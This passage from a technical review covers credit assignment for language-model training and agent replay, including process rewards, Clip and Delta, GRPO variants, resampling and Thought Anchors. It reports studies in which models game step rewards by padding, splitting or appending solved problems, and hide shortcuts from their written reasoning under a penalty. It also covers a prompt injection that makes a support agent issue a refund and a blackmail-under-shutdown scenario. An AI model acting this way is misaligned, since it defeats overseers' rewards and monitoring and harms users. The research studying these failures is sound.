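| Robot pushing a block | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Small version of Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

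The new method has the lowest error throughout, though the difference in 20 dimensions is too small to be meaningful. In the fourth row the input matters less than 10 per cent of the time, so a method that always output "not a cause" would also have an error below 10. The attention and random-variation methods did about as well as such a method would.

For the robot and for Breakout, a game in which a ball bounces off a paddle to hit bricks, Chuck and colleagues took the correct answers from the simulator's record of which objects interacted. That record is a reasonable standard for a single push or bounce, but it would not show which of two pushes, made many steps earlier, deserves credit for a final result. They measured only the accuracy of the causal judgements and did not train an agent on them.

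In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) had already used such judgements as a reward. They defined what an agent controls as the actual effect of its action minus the normal effect, which is the average effect of the actions it might have taken. They trained a network to separate controlled effects from normal ones in video-game images. It correctly attributed the movement of a pushed box, or a distant light switched on by a button, to the agent's action. Another network, trained to predict the agent's action from the images, was right 88 per cent of the time in one game but did not pick out the parts of the image that the agent controlled. Rewarding agents for discovering new controlled effects substantially improved exploration.

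Corcoll and colleagues point out that their measure is the advantage when the effect is the return. In the two-query run, it would therefore credit B and not A.

### What the simulator supplies

COCOA and the network that Corcoll and colleagues trained can learn from an agent's ordinary experience, but the other four studies rely on information that an ordinary training run doesn't provide. Li and colleagues can restore any earlier state. Triantafyllou and colleagues know every player's policy and every random draw. Herlau supplies the graph. Chuck and colleagues learn the dependencies but still start from a list of objects and their positions. A language model's run is a long text, and someone has to decide what its variables are before applying any of these definitions.

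A software agent in a sandbox can often be restored to an earlier state, but doing so recovers less than it does in the skill-or-luck task. In that task, a replay with one useless action changed soon rejoins the recorded run. A language-model agent keeps its earlier messages in view, so changing one message makes every later state new, and the rest of the run is sampled again.

Suppose such an agent succeeds half the time from some point on, and a recorded run succeeded. If one replaces a useless message at that point and continues, half of the new runs fail, so the message appears to deserve a credit of 0.5, all of it due to luck. Rerunning with the original message as well would remove this error, but the comparison would then estimate how much the message helps on average. That is the advantage again, and it does not establish what caused the recorded success. The estimate also requires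 many reruns. With 100 reruns of each kind, it has a standard error of about 0.07, and repeating this for every turn of a 64-turn run would take 12,800 reruns.

Reusing the random draws behind the model's words could keep the two runs closer together. Triantafyllou and colleagues do something similar for their card players, using a rule for what the same draw would have produced under different probabilities. They warn that other rules fit the same probabilities but imply different outcomes for the imagined run. In a simulation, the experimenter can choose one rule and treat it as true, but a real agent's behaviour does not show which rule is correct.

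## Experiments that train language models on step rewards

No simulator is available to show what each step of a written mathematics solution contributed, so methods that reward steps usually score them with a process reward model, which is trained on solutions whose steps are already labeled. Most of the experiments use mathematics because a program can check the final answers, which lets researchers measure whether the step rewards helped.

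### How steps get their labels

People can label the steps by hand. Lightman and colleagues published a large set of these labels, PRM800K, in 2023. According to Setlur and colleagues, a process reward model trained on such labels learns to score correct steps above incorrect and irrelevant ones. But labeling by hand is expensive, and Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *SPARK* that PRM800K covers only 12,000 problems.

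Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) replaces the human markers with a language model. It cuts a solution off after some step, has the model finish it several times, and labels the step good if the continuations reach the right answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) uses a version in which the model writes eight continuations and the step counts as good if at least one of them reaches the right answer.

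This test is lenient. If each continuation succeeds with probability q, the step passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. A blunder that halves q from 0.5 to 0.25 only lowers the chance of passing from 99.6 to 90 per cent. A useless step leaves q unchanged, so it is as likely to pass as the step before it. In the two-query run, all three steps would pass, because every continuation succeeds once the agent has sent B. Other versions use the share of successful continuations as the score, but a useless step still gets the same score as the step before it, which is close to 1 on an easy problem.

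*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels like these, which estimate a step's value, from labels that judge whether the step itself is correct. It points out that a logically correct step may not make a right answer more likely. The distinction hardly matters for a coincidental step. Both kinds of label would accept the note in the two-query run, because it contains no error and does not stop the agent from succeeding.

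Rahman and colleagues produced correctness labels without human graders or known answers. Another language model, the verifier, judged every step of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, and the majority verdict became the label. They then trained process reward models on the labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first wrong step. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

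| Source of the labels | Model that only marks steps | Model that also explains its marks |
|---|---|---|
| One check, answer unknown | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Verifier that knows the right answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote on each step, answer unknown | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Giving the verifier the correct answer helped, but less than voting did. When a solution ends in the right answer, the verifier may accept flawed earlier steps, a weakness that Math-Shepherd's labels share. However, the differences are small, and voting benefited from 16 checks.

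### Paying for every step

In an early experiment with such scores, Gao and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned the process reward model's score, between 0 and 1. As training went on, the solutions grew longer but their steps became shorter and emptier, until some consisted of a single word or an emoji.

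In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula" and "Solve" as separate steps without doing any of them, and each scored at least 0.93. Later steps, such as "ready", "nothing" and an emoji, scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution scored 146.42, so it must have had well over a hundred steps.

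The process reward model gave the emoji low scores. But the lowest possible score is zero, so the language model always increased its total reward by adding another step, even a bad one. This incentive is stronger than the one calculated earlier for splitting a job into several steps, because the empty steps earned reward whether or not the answer was right. In the earlier case, the bonus depended on success, and each extra step could fail.

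After one pass through the training problems, the share of the MATH test set that the model solved fell from 24.9 per cent to 11.2 per cent. Training with reward for right answers alone raised it from 24.9 per cent to 30.6 per cent.

Two familiar remedies for padding, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, did not reliably work. Gao and colleagues padded a sound solution to a problem about baseball cards with lines such as "Step done", copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence, and compared its reward with that of the original. Under the penalty, the first two kinds of padding still produced a much higher reward than the original. With enough copies of the last sentence, the padded solution also received a higher reward than the original under either remedy.

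### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies of their own. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

reward for step k = min(scoreₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.7, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and one that scores 0.2 loses 0.5. An extra step can therefore never add reward, and an emoji reduces it. But the rule creates a mild incentive to merge steps. Three steps that score 0.5 each lose 0.6 in total, while a single step that combines them and also scores 0.5 loses only 0.2.

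The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one's:

reward for step k = scoreₖ − scoreₖ₊₁

The step before the last keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for a right answer. If a solution has five steps, the rewards from the second step onwards are:

(score₂ − score₃) + (score₃ − score₄) + score₄ = score₂

Everything after the second step cancels, so the model cannot raise the credit of an early step by adding more steps later.

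Delta resembles the potential differences of the shaping theorem, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. The rewards of a whole solution add up to the score of its first step, which the model chooses, so the total depends on the policy. The update also credits each step with its own score plus the final result. If an empty heading scores 0.95 and a useful calculation scores 0.8, the heading gets more credit at that point, provided that the model can do the calculation afterwards. Applying Clip first removes this preference because both scores are above the threshold and become zero, which may be why the two worked best together.

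| Reward | MATH accuracy, most likely answer | MATH accuracy, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Right answers only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The remedies prevented the collapse but added little to the gains from rewarding right answers. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the clipped differences improved accuracy on sampled answers for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When each model gave its most likely answer, one of the six was slightly less accurate with them. The step scores seem to contain some useful information, but much less than one would expect from the damage they did in raw form.

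### Splitting steps and merging them

Rahman and colleagues compared four ways to use their process reward model in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. In this experiment, each group had 16 solutions. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every word in that solution, unless a rule changes it.

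Let n be the number of steps in a solution, k the number marked correct, and y the process reward model's final output, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

- Process-Aware uses only the verdict, so the reward is y.
- Step-Augmented adds the share of correct steps, so the reward is 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.
- Selective Advantage starts from the Process-Aware advantage. It sets this to zero for correct steps in solutions with a negative advantage and for incorrect steps in the others.
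- Global Step-Reward gives each step +1/n if it is correct and −1/n if not. It standardises these numbers over all steps in the group and credits each step with its own number plus all later ones. The final advantage is 0.8 times the Process-Aware advantage plus 0.2 times this sum.

Under the Step-Augmented rule, the model learned to split simple operations into several steps. One problem was to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Converting the two numbers to ordinary notation took three steps in the first solution and ten in the second, including one that only identified 17 as a number in base b. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70.

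The incentive to add steps is small, but GRPO can magnify it because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If every step is correct, k/n is 1 however many steps there are. If the process reward model marks one step wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises k/n from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But suppose all 16 solutions in a group get a favourable verdict, half with 18 correct steps out of 19 and half with 38 out of 39. Their advantages are then −1 and +1, the same as if the short solutions had been wrong and the long ones right. Once the model solves most problems, small differences in the step score can therefore dominate the update.

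Selective Advantage also led to ever longer solutions when Rahman and colleagues used it without penalizing the number of steps. They explain that the process reward model had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so Selective Advantage had little to filter.

Selective Advantage can favour padding even if every mark is accurate. Suppose half the solutions are right, with an advantage of +1 for right solutions and −1 for wrong ones, and the model is equally likely to write a line of filler or go straight to the next real step. The filler never affects the answer and is always marked correct, while the real step contains an error in one in five failed solutions. Under the plain rule, success reinforces the filler as much as failure discourages it, so the average push is zero, as it was for the useless note. Under Selective Advantage, failed solutions no longer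 discourage the filler but still discourage the real step when it contains an error, so the average push towards filler is 0.025 on the scale used for the note.

Global Step-Reward without a step penalty had the opposite result. The model put its whole solution inside a single pair of step markers. Rahman and colleagues explain that one correct step then earns 1/1, while each step of a longer solution earns only a fraction. The process reward model still divided the text into parts to check it, but it typically marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

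The fractions in a longer solution also add up to 1, so much of the pressure must come from the standardisation. Suppose a group contains eight correct solutions with one step and eight with five steps. The 48 steps earn 16 in total, an average of 1/3. The rule subtracts this average once from a one-step solution and five times from a five-step one. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the opening words of the short solutions +2.24 and those of the long ones −2.24, although every step is correct. The verdicts contribute nothing because they are all the same, so the update depends entirely on how the model divided its text into steps.

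| Reward | Average accuracy | What the model exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 29.7 | |
| Known right answers | 38.0 | |
| Process-Aware | 41.1 | Appended solved problems, if the format was unrestricted |
| Step-Augmented | Lowest of the four rules | Split steps |
| Selective Advantage | 44.0 | Split steps, if they carried no penalty |
| Global Step-Reward | 41.2 | Merged steps, if they carried no penalty |

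The averages cover MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition. Each year of AIME has 30 problems, so solving one more raises the average by 1.1 points. Selective Advantage leads Process-Aware by 2.9 points, or about two or three AIME problems, which is too little to rank the two rules with confidence. The figures for Selective Advantage and Global Step-Reward probably come from versions with a step penalty.

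Process-Aware, the simplest rule, did nearly as well as the best one, although it ignores the marks on individual steps. At first, the model trained with this rule learned to add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case it gave 2.5 as the answer to a question whose correct answer was 204, then multiplied a matrix by −½, and received full reward. Accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The model stopped adding problems once Rahman and colleagues allowed only one answer per solution and nothing after it.

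Liu and colleagues suggest that process reward models are open to such exploitation because their scores are noisy, perhaps because too few steps were labelled. Noise contributed to some of these failures, but more accurate scores would not have prevented the splitting and merging. The statement that 17 is a number in base b, for example, is correct, so an accurate scorer would still mark it as correct. The splitting and merging are possible because these rules count or average over steps, and the model being trained controls where each step ends. Liu and colleagues list methods that merge neighbouring steps or divide the text by a model's confidence, which would reduce that control.

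### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues reward each step by how much it changes the chance that a separate policy, the prover, solves the problem. If the prover solves the problem 30 per cent of the time before a step and 50 per cent after it, the step earns 0.2. A step that restates the question earns about zero.

The choice of prover matters because a very capable one can recover from almost any bad step. If it reaches the right answer after both a good step and a bad one, both steps receive zero reward. A prover that nearly always fails is equally uninformative. In the two-query run, a prover that always sends a query would give no reward to A, B or the note.

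One way to build a stronger prover is to let the model try K times and count it as a success if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. The table gives the reward for two steps under three such provers.

| Effect of the step on one attempt | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises success from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
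| Raises success from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.0008 |

With 32 attempts, the prover's success rate rises noticeably after the small improvement on the hard problem but barely changes after the larger improvement on the easier one. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used progress to guide a search for solutions. A prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32, and a model with 27 billion parameters gained more from a prover with 9 billion than from one of its own size.

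Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on progress rewards added to the outcome reward. Test accuracy was more than 7 per cent higher than with outcome reward alone, and the models reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better for both models, even though they soon overtook it during training. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to exploration, because outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, whereas progress rewards still reinforce the steps that brought the prover closer to an answer.

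When the reward for a step was the prover's chance of success after that step, the models only rephrased the question, and they began every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Rephrasing earned a high reward because the prover's chance of success was already high and the step did not change it. Subtracting the chance of success before the step removes this reward.

Progress is still an advantage, so it would credit whichever of two redundant steps came first. But it gives a coincidental step an expected reward of zero, unlike Math-Shepherd's labels or correctness marks.

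### Milestones on a single problem

Step rewards can also teach a model to solve a problem that it rarely solves after training on outcome reward alone. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before training, the model found the answer, 117, in 3.9 per cent of attempts. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to just 10.2 per cent, because the model had few successes to learn from. When another language model also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, the figure rose to 92.2 per cent.

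These rewards were for specific results that the solution needs, so the model could not earn them with filler. This worked because the solution was known in advance. Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem, and they call the setup idealised.

A variant of the experiment shows that even these rewards have limits. Clay and colleagues first trained a copy of the model to avoid the right answer. When they then trained it with the milestone rewards, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. They interpret this as partial relearning, which may be right, but the model also collected most of its step rewards without succeeding at the task.

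### Rewards unrelated to correctness

In the pigeon experiments, food that came regardless of behaviour often brought out things the birds already tended to do. Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported something similar in language models. According to Clay and colleagues' summary, training with random or even incorrect rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models. It also made Qwen2.5-Math reason in computer code more often, something it already did before this training. Other model families did not show the same gains.

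Rahman and colleagues, who also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did not find this effect. When they rewarded solutions by coin flip, accuracy stayed at 29.7 per cent.

Clay and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 mathematics problems and reproduced the improvement. When they used 10,000 varied prompts from ordinary chat instead, the model improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. They conclude that random rewards help only if the prompts are narrow and the model already leans strongly towards good answers. When they trained OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics problems, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while its other abilities stayed largely intact.

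This account does not fully settle the conflict, because Rahman and colleagues also used only mathematics problems. But they used 17,000 of them, so the model trained on each one less often. They had also trained the model beforehand on 113,000 worked solutions in a fixed format, which may have replaced the habit that random rewards would otherwise have strengthened.

Clay and colleagues reason that a model's likely responses come up more often and so collect more reward by chance. This cannot be the whole mechanism, because under a plain policy gradient, frequent small pushes towards a common action balance rare large pushes away from it, as they did for the note. Random drift could upset the balance, and so could GRPO's limit on each update. With the setting that Rahman and colleagues used, GRPO stops pushing a word's probability up once it has risen by 20 per cent, or down once it has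 fallen by 20 per cent. A word with probability 0.9 cannot rise by 20 per cent, so the limit never stops its increases, but it stops its decreases at 0.72. As a result, random rewards can make common words even more common.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A step reward can also be negative, and a penalty can teach a model to hide a step instead of avoiding it. In October 2026, Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

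The penalty applied to mentioning a shortcut, so the model could stop mentioning it and still benefit from taking it. This is worse than padding for working out afterwards which steps produced a result, because the penalty removed steps that mattered from the record, whereas padding adds useless ones. Google cites the incident as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

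## Replaying and ablating the runs of language-model agents

A penalty like the one in Google's training run can remove important steps from the record. If the record is complete, a researcher can rerun the agent from a chosen step, because a language model keeps nothing between calls except the text it receives. The researcher cuts the record at that step, changes the step, feeds the text back to the model and lets the run continue. The text then serves as a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

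### Restarting a recorded run

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for an exact restart. The trace is everything the system recorded before a given step. It is the whole state if, whatever message one inserts at that step, it gives the same probabilities for everything afterwards as the system's complete state would. This holds when the trace contains everything later steps depend on, including tool replies, stored memories and the choice of which agent acts next. One can draw a missing random ingredient afresh, which adds noise but no bias. If anything else is missing, such as a database that has changed since the run, the guarantee fails.

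Restoring a software agent's text does not restore the files on its disk, which are also part of its state. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt these files by starting a fresh container for each restart and repeating every recorded command up to the chosen step. Across 708 restarts, 99.99 per cent of the 11,702 commands gave the same return code as before, and in 707 restarts every command did.

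Repeating an agent's commands is safe only in a sandbox. An agent cannot take back an email it has sent to a customer, and repeating the command would send another. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for finding the step that caused a failure, but it does not cover agents that use real tools with side effects. Its demonstrations use simulated tools that give reproducible replies.

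Changing one step in a log and keeping the rest saves money, but the later steps may not be what would have followed the change. Gonuguntla tested this by handing runs over to a different model partway through. After an early handover, 74 to 77 per cent of the runs departed from the log at the next action, compared with 6 to 35 per cent when the same model continued. Anyone who relied on the log would have judged 92 to 97 per cent of the later decisions in situations that never arose.

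The same model can also produce output that differs from its own log, even at temperature 0, where it should always pick its most probable word. In Gonuguntla's tests, one small model did so in 90 to 96 per cent of restarts and a larger one in about half. The two models stored their numbers in different compressed formats, so size may not explain the difference. Rounding is part of the cause. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on which other requests it is processing, and a different order can change the rounded total slightly, sometimes enough to change the model's choice between two almost equally probable words.

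Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested whether estimates of credit are reproducible. At words where the model had nearly chosen an alternative, Matteson forced each of the two options, continued the run several times from each, and took the difference in success rate as the credit. Repeating the identical measurement changed the sign of the credit, or moved it to or from zero, in 9 to 23 per cent of the cases where any of the estimates was non-zero. Feeding the text in afresh, instead of resuming the model's saved internal state, raised that rate by a further 14 to 28 percentage points. All these discrepancies disappeared with server software that always adds numbers in the same order.

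These errors average out to about zero, so they should do little harm to training that averages over many steps. They matter more for picking out the few critical words in one run. For one model, only about a third of the words that either method selected were selected by both.

### What deleting a message measures

A researcher can delete a step, resample it by letting the same model write another, or substitute a step that should be better.

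| Change | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Delete the step | How much it mattered that there was a step here at all |
| Resample the step | How much better it was than what the model usually does here |
| Substitute a better step | Whether the run could still have succeeded from here |

Suppose one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. They succeed 80 per cent of the time with a good plan, 60 per cent with an ordinary one and 30 per cent with none, and the planner writes good and ordinary plans equally often. Deletion gives the good plan a credit of 0.5 and the ordinary one 0.3. If each plan is instead compared with the planner's average success rate of 0.7, the credits are 0.1 and −0.1. Deletion therefore gives the ordinary plan positive credit, even though the planner would do better to write the good one.

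Chen and colleagues prove that this gap is a bias that more reruns cannot remove. Deleting a message changes what every later agent reads, so the original run is compared with a situation that hardly ever occurs in normal operation. The bias is at most the difference between the best and worst expected results, multiplied by a measure of how far deletion changes the later agents' input. In teams whose agents read each other's messages word for word, that measure is close to 1, because an agent almost never sends an empty message.

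The bias shifts the credit of every message at a given point by the same amount, 0.4 in the example, so it does not change which plan ranks higher. It would not change the expected gradient in a plain policy gradient method either, because the shift acts as a baseline. But it does distort comparisons between agents. An agent that always writes the same indispensable message gets a large credit under deletion, even though there is nothing for training to improve at that point.

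Chen and colleagues also measured the effect at 150 points in a team of three agents solving mathematics problems. They looked closely at 52 points where the first agent's message strongly influenced the final answer and different messages led to different success rates. Deleting the message lowered the success rate by only 2 percentage points on average, but the middle half of the changes ranged from a gain of 8 to a loss of 19. Some of this spread is sampling noise, since the normal success rate at each point came from just 16 reruns. The small average drop suggests that the later agents often manage without the plan and so act as a backup for it.

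### Crediting messages by continuing the run

C3, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, samples several alternative messages at each decision, runs the rest of the team to the end after each one, and credits each message with its average result minus the average result of the others. When the trace is the whole state, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Zhang (2026) collected 84 works up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, and only C3 explicitly estimated the counterfactual credit of single messages.

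To check the estimates, Chen and colleagues compared them with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations of each message. Using four continuations, C3's rankings of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 had little room to improve. A critic, a network trained to predict the result from the text, reached 0.29 and stayed below C3 even with four times as much training data, but it needs no reruns once trained.

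These figures come from a team of two agents. In longer chains, the method could barely rank the first agent's messages. When Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and ranked the messages with each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The correlation fell partly because the noise grew somewhat, but mainly because the first message mattered less. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, and its restatements are about equally good.

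*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026, a different Zhang) found a similar problem with single agents. It took 172 turns from runs in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, and measured each turn's credit twice, using 16 continuations of every action each time. The sizes of the credits correlated at 0.736 between the two measurements, but their ranks correlated at only 0.330. A few turns with large effects could produce this pattern if most turns have effects too small to rank. Only 3 of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero. Agreement on the order of turns within a single run was better, with a median of 0.600 across the 29 runs where it could be calculated.

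Chen and colleagues also used C3 to train a team of two agents built on the model Qwen3-4B, with C3's credits as the advantage. They sampled two plans for each problem and four solutions for each plan. The trained team solved 82.8 per cent of MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Teams trained with a method that gives every message in a run the same credit solved 74.5 per cent, and those trained with a method that uses a critic solved 69.3 per cent.

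Those results are for agents limited to 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048, the untrained team scored 88.5 per cent, C3 raised this to 89.5, and the other two methods reached 89.0 and 88.9. (The 89.0 is from a checkpoint saved before that method's training broke down.) Much of the 8-point lead may therefore come from learning to fit a solution into a short message. C3 still used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than the critic method, because it regenerates only the messages after the one under test.

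### Why an irrelevant early step appears to matter

Shah's Causal Agent Replay (CAR) applies resampling to failures. In the main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund does the harm, but the agent decided to do it in the previous step.

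CAR resamples each step in turn, lets the agent continue several times, and compares the failure rate with the recorded failure. Suppose the agent makes the wrong decision half the time. Resampling the decision avoids the refund in half of the new runs, but so does resampling the harmless lookup, because the agent then has to make the decision again. The lookup therefore appears to have an effect of 0.5, as the useless message in a lucky run did earlier.

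Shah addresses this with the point-of-commitment rule, which assigns blame to the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In the example, resampling the confirmation changes nothing because the refund has already gone out, so the rule correctly identifies the decision. C3 avoids the problem differently, by also continuing the run several times from the message under test.

The step to which the rule assigns blame can depend on the number of reruns. If a later step has a small real effect, a few reruns will miss it and the rule will assign blame to the decision. With thousands of reruns, the small effect becomes clear and the rule assigns blame to the later step, even if the decision had a much larger effect.

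Testing one step at a time also gives misleading totals when steps interact, so CAR can calculate Shapley values as well. It holds some steps as recorded, resamples the others, and averages how much each step adds to the failure rate. Shah tested this on an artificial model that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong with probability 0.3. The failure rate is then 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with one held and 1 with both, so each step's exact Shapley value is:

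½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

CAR recovered 0.44 and 0.45 for two of the steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. Resampling one step at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.7 for the later one, which add up to far more than the total. The point-of-commitment rule found the single pivotal step in a separate artificial model.

Shah validated CAR only on such artificial models, where the correct answer is known. These models have two or three clean steps, while a real run may have a hundred that all depend on one another. In the interaction test, both steps were necessary for the failure, so the test does not show how CAR treats redundant causes.

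Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the step at fault takes much less compute than replaying the run. The best accuracy Shah cites for this on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, is about 14 per cent. That result is from the benchmark's original tests, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Shah reports no score for CAR on Who&When.

### Which sentences of reasoning matter

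A model's written reasoning is also a run, with sentences as its steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 attempts by a 14-billion-parameter model to solve hard mathematics questions. They chose ten questions that the model answered correctly 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The attempts averaged 144 sentences. From each sentence they generated 100 continuations, then compared the final answers when the model kept the sentence with those when it wrote one with a different meaning.

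Sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or backtracked had the largest effect on its answers, and calculations had a smaller one. But when Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, as earlier studies had done, calculations had the largest effect.

These results are compatible. A model that has to answer immediately needs the calculation to be written out already. If it can continue, it will usually do the missing calculation a few sentences later, because the calculation is still part of the plan. Credit therefore goes to the plan when the model is allowed to continue and to the calculation when it is not.

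Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how much each later sentence changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 attempts, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Two reasonable measures of one sentence's influence on another can therefore give largely different results.

### Restated steps as backups

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examined what happens when a model writes a deleted idea again later. Let S be the original sentence and R a later restatement, which the model writes only if S is missing. Either is enough for the answer Y:

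- R = not S
- Y = S or R

In the recorded run, S = 1 and R = 0. Deleting S makes R = 1, so the answer stays the same and S appears to have no effect, although the model used that sentence. In this kind of preemption the backup never starts, so the record contains no restatement from which the researcher could spot the problem. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition still counts S as a cause, because it allows R to be held at its actual value of 0.

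Macar and colleagues do something close to this in practice. When the deleted idea reappears, they resample again from that point. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts it takes before its idea stops reappearing. They then measure the sentence's effect using only the runs in which nothing similar appears later.

They applied the method to a scenario in which a model playing a company's AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and could blackmail the executive responsible. For each of four models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept restatements out, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail stood out as more important. Statements about the model's own survival took only one to four attempts to remove and had almost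 no effect on the outcome.

The method selects runs in which the idea happened not to recur, instead of removing the idea by intervention, as the formal definition does. This is a weakness because the selected runs may be unusual in other respects. A model that never returns to an important idea may have taken a different approach altogether.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other runs barely changed the rate of blackmail, but sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point sometimes eliminated it. The model often ignored or soon overrode the handwritten and borrowed sentences, so a test that relied on them would have made these thoughts appear to have little effect.

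Sometimes no single sentence is responsible for a model's answer. In another experiment, a prompt hinted at a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues moved longer and longer portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they moved more sentences. The hint had slightly biased many steps, which a search for a single responsible step would have missed.

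### Decorative steps

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning steps that have almost no effect. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in the original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps also changed, to test whether it is sufficient. A step's score is the average size of the two effects.

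Suppose a model calculates a result and then checks it. If the calculation is intact, changing the numbers in the check may not affect the answer. If the calculation is wrong and the check is right, the model may recover the right answer from the check. If the effects in these two cases are 0 and 0.8, the check scores their average, 0.4, whereas a test that only deleted the check would have scored it 0. If the check has no effect in either case, it scores 0, and Zhao and colleagues call it decorative.

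On the MATH problems, about 35 per cent of the steps written by the large model Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60 per cent of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. These figures probably include some steps that matter, because the test makes the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues found that this kind of test undervalues plans, which affect the answer through the steps that follow them.

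Zhao and colleagues then removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from 300 solutions and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate the remaining steps. The model's accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 per cent, while its average solution shrank by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper's abstract reports a 66 per cent reduction, which is close to the share of tokens that remained. On a set of easier problems, accuracy rose from 76 to 87 per cent.

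### Substituting a corrected step

Resampling helps little when the new samples are almost never better. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) worked with 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. They gave the same model its failed attempt and a correct solution, and asked it to find the first error and write one replacement step. They discarded replacements that contained the final answer.

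| Continuing from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| The original error | 0.0713% | 29 |
| The point just before the error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| The corrected step | 1.56% | 80 |

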